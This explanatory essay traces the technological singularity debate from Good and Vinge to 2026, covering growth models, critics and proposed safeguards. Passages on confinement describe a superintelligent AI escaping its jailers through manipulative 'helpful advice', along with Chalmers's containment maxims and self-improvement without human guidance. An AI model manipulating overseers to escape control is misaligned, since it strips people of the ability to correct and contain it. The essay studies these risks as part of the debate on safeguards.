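# The public debate on the technological singularity and what it has done to prepare for the risks

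## What the singularity means and how a debate could lead to safeguards

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which artificial intelligence (AI) drives change faster than people can predict, follow or control. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and philosophers and business leaders took it up later. In 2026, several technology executives said that the singularity had begun (Kahn, *Welcome to the singularity*, 2026). Some of the people who developed the idea also warned of its dangers, from mass unemployment to human extinction. Warnings reduce these dangers only if people act on them, so a practical question is whether the debate has produced any safeguards, meaning measures that make harm less likely or less severe.

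### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows beyond any finite limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in 1958. He recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about technical progress so rapid that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human life could not go on as before. Von Neumann apparently had ordinary human progress in mind.

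*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, meant a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not before 2000. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reprints the full passage, including Good's remark that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point.

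Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, applied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence in a 1983 magazine article and set out the idea more fully at a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) named four routes to such intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that a person and a computer think as one, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected a break in history because superhuman minds would solve problems much faster. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests faster still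 would differ from people as much as people differ from animals, and Vinge wrote that at that point "our models must be discarded".

Vinge's essay is a founding text of the debate, yet he doubted that safeguards would work. He argued that even governments terrified of the singularity would not stop it, because each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. He thought confinement would fail too, since a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would, over years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that set him free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. These arguments rest on analogy and a bleak view of competition, and the only bans Vinge mentioned came from fiction. He did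 allow that people, who would set the singularity in motion, have some freedom to choose its "initial conditions".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil both popularized and changed the idea of the singularity. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, described a period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it permanently transforms human life. He began with how exponential growth deceives people. In his example, a lake owner goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water. The pads double seven times, a 128-fold increase, and he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Kurzweil held that the rate of innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The growth curve would look vertical to an unaided human, though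 it would remain finite.

Kurzweil expected humans to merge with their technology until nobody could tell person from machine. Controlling something cleverer than people would then be less of a problem, because people themselves would become cleverer. He conceded that the singularity would also amplify people's power to act on destructive impulses. Vinge had hoped that enhancing human minds would be a safer route, but he was less comfortable than Kurzweil with the outcome. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite".

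### Superintelligence and self-improvement

Good's ultraintelligent machine is now usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) placed superintelligence on a scale. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then restated Good's reasoning as three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. "Soon" means within decades.

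Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples include disasters, lack of inclination and deliberate prevention. The condition matters for safeguards because a law that halted a dangerous line of research would be a defeater. One can therefore accept Chalmers's whole argument and still reject Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can.

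Chalmers also distinguished intelligence from speed. Suppose engineers double processor speed every two years of their own working time, and the engineers are themselves programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. These intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite limit. Infinite speed is physically impossible, as Chalmers noted, but machines could still be far faster than brains.

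Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discussed a more general equation in which knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and X stays finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg thought some critics were mistaken to read "singularity" as a prediction of that infinity and dismiss the idea as unphysical, since a curve of this kind can describe events well for a time and then mark where the model stops applying.

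The mechanism behind Good's explosion is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that each generation helps build the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state. The improvement can come from better code and chip designs, from data, or from groups of AI agents that divide the work among themselves, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

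How much human involvement the term allows is less settled. *From AGI to ASI* applies it to any cycle in which AI helps with its own research and development, whereas Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reserved it for systems that build better versions of themselves without human guidance. AI companies are already doing the former and, on Scribner's account, only approaching the latter. Anyone who drafts a rule has to choose between these definitions. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, asked how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which set-ups call for stronger safeguards. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that even when a cycle works, gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

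### Three senses and the precautions they call for

By 2007, people were using "singularity" to mean several different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, sorted these meanings into three schools on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), and gave each school a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

**Accelerating change.** The core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim, which Yudkowsky linked to Kurzweil, is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The fitting precaution is to help society adapt. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI put online 722 AI-written mathematical papers that addressed more than 370 open problems, and mathematicians may need months or years to work through them, Kahn reported.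 Although no machine has escaped human control in this example, mathematicians need ways to absorb so many proofs, share out credit and decide what to teach their students. Vinge foresaw the same problem across the whole economy as automation took over increasingly high-level jobs. Adapting to that would mean retraining workers or supporting their incomes.

**The event horizon** is the singularity in Vinge's sense. The core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind, and the strong claim is that the future will then be absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it did. If nobody can name the harm in advance, the sensible precaution is general resilience. A hospital that can run on paper records when its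 network fails is partly protected against a criminal attack, a faulty software update and an accident that no one has imagined. The strong claim would undermine even this advice, because in a wholly unpredictable future nobody could know that paper records would help.

**The intelligence explosion.** Good's core claim is that minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until progress meets physical limits. This risk calls for control over AI that improves AI. Anthropic, another leading AI company, said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software, a figure that Salvaggio cited in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The relevant measures apply inside the company,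 such as requiring human approval before a system changes its successor, or requiring the company to tell the government how much of its research AI now does. Retraining programmers or keeping paper records in hospitals would not reduce this risk. The measures are urgent because, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out, automated research may advance what AI can do faster than it advances safety research, deliberation within the company or society's ability to respond.

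These precautions are compatible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) asks policymakers for more visibility into automated research, ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and help in preparing society to adapt. Yudkowsky likewise thought that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, denies both that superhuman minds are unpredictable and that they would speed up progress.

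Yudkowsky complained that people mash the three schools together into "Singularity paste", and they still do. Sandberg counted nine meanings of the term in the literature, with Yudkowsky's three as the main groups, and noted that Vinge's essay mixes several. The confusion has practical consequences. A minister who hears that the singularity has begun might respond with a retraining scheme, which addresses accelerating change but not an intelligence explosion.

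### Who takes part

Researchers contribute experiments, measurements of what AI systems can do, and models of how fast AI could progress. So far this evidence has not led to agreement. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a field that remains divided over the risks, the timing and whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all, even though many decision makers already treat AI self-improvement as a red line.

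Business leaders decide which systems to train, how quickly, and what to tell outsiders, so their statements can contain information that no academic has. Those statements can also affect share prices. When Salvaggio wrote, Anthropic was days from selling shares to the public and was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

Philosophers analyse concepts and values. Chalmers thought numbered premises were useful because they show opponents exactly what they must deny. He stated his assumptions openly, including that "intelligence" names something one can compare between systems. He argued that whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad depends on how intelligence relates to value, which no benchmark measures. Academics came late to the debate. Few appreciated Good's article at first, and for decades most of the discussion took place in popular books, internet forums and independent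 workshops.

### From argument to checked safeguard

Much has to happen after the debate before it protects anyone. The usual path from debate to safeguards has six steps, though events sometimes skip some of them. For example, a company may make a promise before the public has noticed anything, and an accident can prompt politicians to act without anyone having argued for it.

1. **Someone makes an argument.** It succeeds if it names a harm, explains how the harm would come about and says what would prevent it, clearly enough for an opponent to pick the premise to reject.
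2. **A forum carries it.** A conference, book or open letter succeeds if the argument reaches people who did not already hold it, with its conditions intact.
3. **The public notices.** Recognising the word is not enough. People have to understand the risk and care about it enough to let it affect a vote or a purchase.
4. **Politicians act.** A speech does not count here; a bill that passes, a budget or an order to an agency does.
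5. **A rule or promise results.** The text should make plain who must do what, by when, and what follows if they do not. A voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law obliges a company to keep, usually lacks the last part.
6. **Someone checks it.** The checker needs independence from the company and access to the evidence, and must publish enough for others to judge. Somebody also needs the power to act when the answer is bad.

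An argument can lose its safety content early, when others quote it. Influential texts by Kurzweil, Sandberg and Chalmers each quote Good's passage on the intelligence explosion but stop at the last invention that people need ever make, just before the condition about keeping the machine under control. They drew attention to Good's idea without passing on his warning. Vinge included the condition when he quoted the passage.

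Attention and protection therefore need different measures. Headlines, book sales and polls can show that the first three steps succeeded, but they can all rise without any AI company changing what it does. Evidence of protection comes from companies' actions, such as delaying a release, deciding not to run an experiment, or repairing a fault that an inspector found. The debate deserves credit for these actions only if there is some sign that it contributed, since a company may delay a product simply because it does not work.

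The last step is hard to complete even when everyone involved seems willing. Anthropic commissioned METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. A rule against runaway self-improvement would have to track this speed-up. METR's report of November 2026 estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen by as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with "substantial uncertainty". According to Salvaggio, METR also said that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence behind the estimate, saying it might help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check how METR reached its figure.

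## What scientists and philosophers disagree about

Even full access to METR's evidence would not show whether the speed-up at Anthropic will last. Researchers who disagree about the singularity mostly accept that AI can help improve AI. They differ over whether each improvement makes the next easier or harder, and over how soon a gain inside a laboratory changes anything outside it. Chalmers's three premises are a good place to start.

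### Chalmers's argument, step by step

The first premise is that human-level AI will arrive "before long", which Chalmers took to mean within centuries. He argued first that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, he argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

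The second premise is that human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than humans. It depends on an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

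The argument depends most on its third premise, that AI somewhat above the human level will lead to superintelligence. This premise relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and keep halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious threat to the thesis. He answered that small differences in ability seem to have large effects on what people design, giving the example of Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer when an average person's would have led to nothing important.

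Rationally Speaking (2009), a philosophy blog, complained after an early talk that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, "a pretty grave sin" in a philosopher. The published paper defines all three. It also shows that the argument doesn't require general intelligence, only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about and that rises with the first. This version is harder to dismiss, but its conclusion is weaker. Programming skill might grow explosively and raise scientific skill with it while wisdom barely improves, and Chalmers left open how closely such abilities are linked.

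He thought the most likely defeaters were those that come from people's motives. When he discussed preventing such AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the government would not try, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

Chalmers condensed his precautions into seven maxims:

1. Build human-based AI first, by enhancing or emulating brains, since it would start with human values.
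2. Failing that, give AI values friendly to humans.
3. Make the first systems averse to creating successors.
4. Go slow.
5. Build AI in virtual worlds.
6. Allow "no red pills", meaning no way out of those worlds.
7. Minimize the information that gets in.

Like Vinge, Chalmers did not think confinement would hold a superintelligence, and hoped only that it would hold earlier systems long enough for people to study them. AI companies have since gone against at least two of the maxims. They train language models on vast amounts of human writing, which is the information Chalmers wanted to keep out, and they use those models to help build the next ones.

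### The complexity brake and the charge of implausibility

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the first premise, specifically Kurzweil's date of 2045, in a 2011 *MIT Technology Review* article. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and engineers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were too slow. To copy a brain, for instance, a modeller needs a good scan and must also know how each scanned part behaves.

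Allen and Greaves base their argument on a general claim about science, which they call the "complexity brake". They claim that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In a passage reprinted in the economist Arnold Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with a brain in which evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job.

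AI Impacts, a research group, replied that Allen gave no comparable measures of progress. Slow progress and a long way to go do not show that a field will miss a particular date. The development of large language models since 2011 is stronger evidence against Allen's argument. Their developers took the third route without first explaining the brain. They applied a learning procedure to huge quantities of text, which produced abilities that nobody programmed in and nobody fully understands. The complexity brake may be real in neuroscience, but AI research has largely avoided it. It could still matter later if improving such systems requires understanding them.

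Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, argued in *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016) that true AI is logically possible but utterly implausible, because computers process symbols without understanding them and nobody knew how to build a machine that does understand. He also argued that stories about what a superintelligence would do if it existed give no reason to expect one, and that they distract people from harms that technology already causes.

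Chalmers anticipated the objection about understanding. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Floridi's point about conditional stories is sound, though, and proponents still have to show that the condition is likely. Even if the warnings are a distraction, they could still be correct.

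### How fast would it grow?

Sandberg's growth equation captures much of the remaining dispute if I, the capability of the best AI system, takes the place of knowledge, and AI does the research that raises it:

dI/dt = cI^k

The constant c sets the initial pace, and the exponent k expresses how much a more capable system speeds up further progress. With I = 1 at the start and c = 0.5 per year, three values of k give these results:

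| Years elapsed | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 7.39 | no finite value |

The columns follow the formulas (1 + t/4)², e^(t/2) and 1/(1 − t/4)². The last diverges in year four, when its denominator reaches zero, though something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would slow real growth before then. The first row matters most to anyone watching for an intelligence explosion, because after one year the runaway process is only 14% ahead of the one that quadruples by year four, and ordinary measurement errors could hide a gap of that size.

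Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research group Forethought, ties k to evidence through r, the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Reaching capability I then takes a total effort proportional to I^(1/r). If computing power stays fixed and AI supplies new effort in proportion to its capability, then k = 2 − 1/r, and software progress runs away only if r is greater than 1. An r of 2 gives k = 1.5, an r of 1 gives k = 1, and an r of two-thirds gives k = 0.5.

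The writer Ramez Naam expected a low number. In a passage quoted by the essayist Gwern, he argued that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to create. Suppose the difficulty rises with the square of intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself. The equation gives a less pessimistic result because it lets each system build on earlier work. Under a square law, r is one-half and k is zero, so capability grows at a constant rate.

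### Thorstad's case for slow growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad made a broad case against rapid growth in machine intelligence. He granted, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denied that growth could stay explosive while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. His example was a model in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad found little of the strong evidence that such a claim needs.

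His first evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept chips improving by spending far more on research.

He also pointed to bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the last tenth, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. Self-improving AI would need better hardware, which requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can build those thousands of times faster. Transistors are also nearing physical limits, with the smallest only about ten atoms across. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and protein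 folding.

Thorstad thought Chalmers's Turing example was a poor answer to these objections because it is a single observation from the very start of computing, when researchers had not yet made the easy discoveries. He also thought Chalmers had confused intelligence with a talent for design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

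The best reply to the argument from diminishing returns is that the researchers may improve faster than the problems get harder. The chip figures show how this could happen. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while the effort behind each doubling grew eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. If human engineers had become twice as productive with every new generation of chips, which they did not, they would easily have outpaced that increase, and k would have been about 1.8.

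Thorstad's evidence on chess and weather prediction suggests that an AI would not become twice as good a researcher each time its hardware doubled. His case rests more on this evidence than on ideas becoming harder to find. But the result depends partly on how ability is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers conceded that if his argument for a singularity works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. Two people can therefore look at the same results and disagree about how fast ability grows with hardware because they have chosen different units.

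*Rebooting the Singularity*, a 2025 paper that Davidson co-wrote, answers Thorstad and other sceptics partly by separating a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. The point about safety seems right, because even at k = 1, capability grows more than sevenfold in four years, which is less time than many legislatures take to pass and enforce a law.

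Online discussion of the paper raised a more specific disagreement about how much extra copies of an AI researcher add to research. The paper assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers a company can run. A critic objected that identical copies share the same blind spots, and doubted that five copies of ChatGPT would have ideas five times as good as one. Davidson's co-author replied that copies of an imaginary engineer called Ava could retrain and specialize, while a company that hires more humans has to hire less and less talented people. The critic agreed that a few copies would add output roughly in proportion, but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas would become a "groupthink factory". An AI company could test this by giving the same research project to ten copies and then to a thousand.

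### AI as a normal technology

Thorstad disputes the speed of growth, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that it matters as much as both sides suppose. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that however fast AI methods improve, companies must still turn them into products, people must decide to use them, and organizations must rearrange their work, and that each stage has its own speed limit.

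Their examples come mostly from places where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which does not help a doctor who has not yet spotted it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developers needed more than two decades because they could not let the cars learn by crashing. Factories had electric power for nearly forty years before it did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines.

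Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the quantity I. They argue that the important quantity is power over the environment, which people gain by using tools, including AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. They therefore make a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

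Recent results cast doubt on the forecasting half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026, as AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie; in 2025 they had led by 20. These results do not strictly contradict the prediction, because a tie is not a meaningful win and the questions covered more than geopolitics. Narayanan and Kapoor expected trained humans to be close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. If they are right, the bots' rapid gains should now level off. If the bots clearly beat the professionals in 2027, that would be hard to reconcile with their view.

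AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses of *AI as Normal Technology*, including that AI will spread slowly through the economy, that its progress has speed limits, and that control is enough without alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend). The strongest objection is that an intelligence explosion may not require AI to spread widely, because a company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt its systems. Anthropic, for example, already uses Claude to write most of its code.

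Narayanan and Kapoor concede that self-improvement might speed up the development of AI methods without limit, though they expect automation to increase gradually. They are less worried than their critics because they think AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it. But slow adoption elsewhere would not protect anyone if a system could do serious harm from inside the company that trained it.

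### What the results of 2026 can tell us

The proofs that AI models produced in 2026 bear most directly on claims about what machines could never do. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central conjectures of analysis. By the next day it was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the 1970s. These results challenge the view, which Floridi held in 2016, that high-level machine reasoning is implausible.

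They provide much less evidence about k. Mathematics has hardly any of the bottlenecks that Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because an AI can try an idea, have a computer check it and try again, without a laboratory or a patient. Medicine still depends on slow trials in patients. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a large trial its drug for lung scarring, rentosertib, which AI helped to find. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. A more capable model might choose a better drug, but researchers would still have to wait just as long for patients' lungs to respond.

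One result supports both camps. Computers multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices, whenever they run a neural network. Over several decades, mathematicians had reduced the steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices from about n³ to about n^2.37. OpenAI published a method in October that takes about n^2.25 steps, and in November its models proved that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier (2026) described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. AI found an improvement that had eluded people, but the proof fits Thorstad's warning that some algorithms may be close to their best possible performance. The practical effect may be small, since the methods with the best exponents are usually faster only on matrices larger than anyone uses.

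Experiments slow AI research more than they slow mathematics but less than they slow medicine. They run on computers, so they finish faster than drug trials, but large ones occupy thousands of scarce chips for weeks. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a weak guide to progress. If programming takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the team works twice as fast. Any further gain must come from the other half, which includes waiting for experiments.

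METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is better evidence because it concerns results, but it is not enough to determine k. In the table above, the process with k = 0.5 also doubles its speed, from 0.5 a year at the start to 1 a year in year four, while its percentage growth halves from 50% a year to 25%. Researchers would need several years of such estimates to tell a runaway process from one whose percentage growth is falling, and they would have to separate the effect of better AI from that of extra chips and staff.

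### Views of history and the record of forecasts

When measurements leave so much uncertain, people rely on their view of how technology usually develops. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) concluded that the main camps disagree more about the history and future of technological change than about the technology itself. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". The two camps disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and how technology develops over the long run.

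Kurzweil and Thorstad disagree about whether technological growth can keep accelerating. Both accept that rapid growth in any single technology eventually levels off, tracing an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil argues that each new technology takes over from the last and grows faster. Thorstad points to world population, which had grown so fast that a model published in 1960 projected an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth then slowed. Fisher and Severini found an older example in the historian Henry Adams, who predicted in 1909 that the progress of thought would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

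Temperament also contributes to the disagreement. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whom Fisher and Severini cite, attributed his fear of human extinction to being "mildly depressed". They based their conclusion on what each side has written, so it explains how people defend their expectations better than why they hold them. It fits grand claims about the direction of history better than it fits r and the value of a thousandth copy, which companies could measure.

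Past forecasts give some indication of which camp has been closer to the truth, though the answer depends on the period. The early enthusiasts were too optimistic. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, a date he later disowned. Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but were still too low, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

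Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

Narayanan and Kapoor would give the mathematics score little weight, since they think benchmarks are a poor measure of usefulness in real work. They would find the revenue harder to dismiss, because it comes from customers. However, neither figure measures intelligence, and eighteen months is a short time over which to judge predictions about decades.

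Longer-range forecasts remain cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both dates assume that this happens this century, rather than later or never. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's proofs. Todd's results give some reason to suspect that the dates are too late, particularly the superforecasters', but people who underestimated revenue over eighteen months may still be right about whole professions over twenty years.

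### What each side would do

Chalmers's position calls for caution while AI systems are still weak enough to study, which means developing them slowly, restricting their access to the world, and making them reluctant to build successors. *Rebooting the Singularity* supports acting early even if growth falls well short of an explosion. Allen and Greaves's argument gives no reason for special measures before 2045 unless the complexity brake visibly fails. Floridi would put the effort into reducing harms that technology already causes.

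Thorstad would treat the risks as less urgent but keep some precautions, such as the windfall clause, a commitment by AI companies to share profits above a certain level. He thinks these clauses are worth having, but less pressing if nobody expects runaway growth. He also warns that safety methods designed for today's systems may be useless for later ones, just as methods designed for older, rule-based programs would be useless for neural networks.

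Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability of society to absorb many kinds of failure. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of their work, Narayanan summarized their advice to policymakers as "improve resilience, promote diffusion". Their essay adds engineering tools such as audits, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

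Least privilege is close to what Chalmers wanted from his virtual worlds, and his opponents could accept it because it also limits the damage from ordinary software faults. Both sides should also be able to accept better measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy, and an estimate of r would reduce much of it. AI companies could report each year how much research effort their AI systems supplied, how much computing power they used and how much their models improved. A few companies would have to do some paperwork and give up some secrecy, but the reports might give governments a year or two of warning if the sceptics are wrong.

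The agreement would probably end if the reports showed r rising above 1. Chalmers's maxims would then imply slowing down, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect drastic restrictions to make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

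## The conferences, books and open letters that spread the idea

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, publicly proposed slowing down ten years before Chalmers published his maxims. In an essay in *Wired* in April 2000, he wrote that he wanted scientists to stop developing some technologies altogether. Few people took up his proposal, but over the next 25 years the argument spread from magazines and paid conferences to scientific societies, a bestselling book and open letters with thousands of signatures.

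### Bill Joy and the Stanford panel

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that his alarm began with a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage about people who depend on machines so completely that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy saw merit in the passage, though its author turned out to be Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

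Joy worried most about technology that copies itself. A nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to let small groups cause comparable destruction with knowledge alone. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He admitted that this would need inspections on an unprecedented scale. He also wanted scientists to swear something like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues who broke it.

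Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to the international convention of 1972. The model is weaker than he suggested, because the convention gave nobody the power to carry out inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. If anything, the episode supports what Joy wrote about inspections more than it supports his optimism.

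On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought Joy to Stanford University to debate with Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and five other speakers. According to the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, Hofstadter asked them whether machines would surpass people intellectually and spiritually in the coming century. An attendee's notes, reprinted in the Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), show that Joy found little support. Moravec thought relinquishment was hopeless because the technology was so easy to develop. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, argued that a ban would spread ignorance, leave the technology to "bad guys" and stop it from saving lives.

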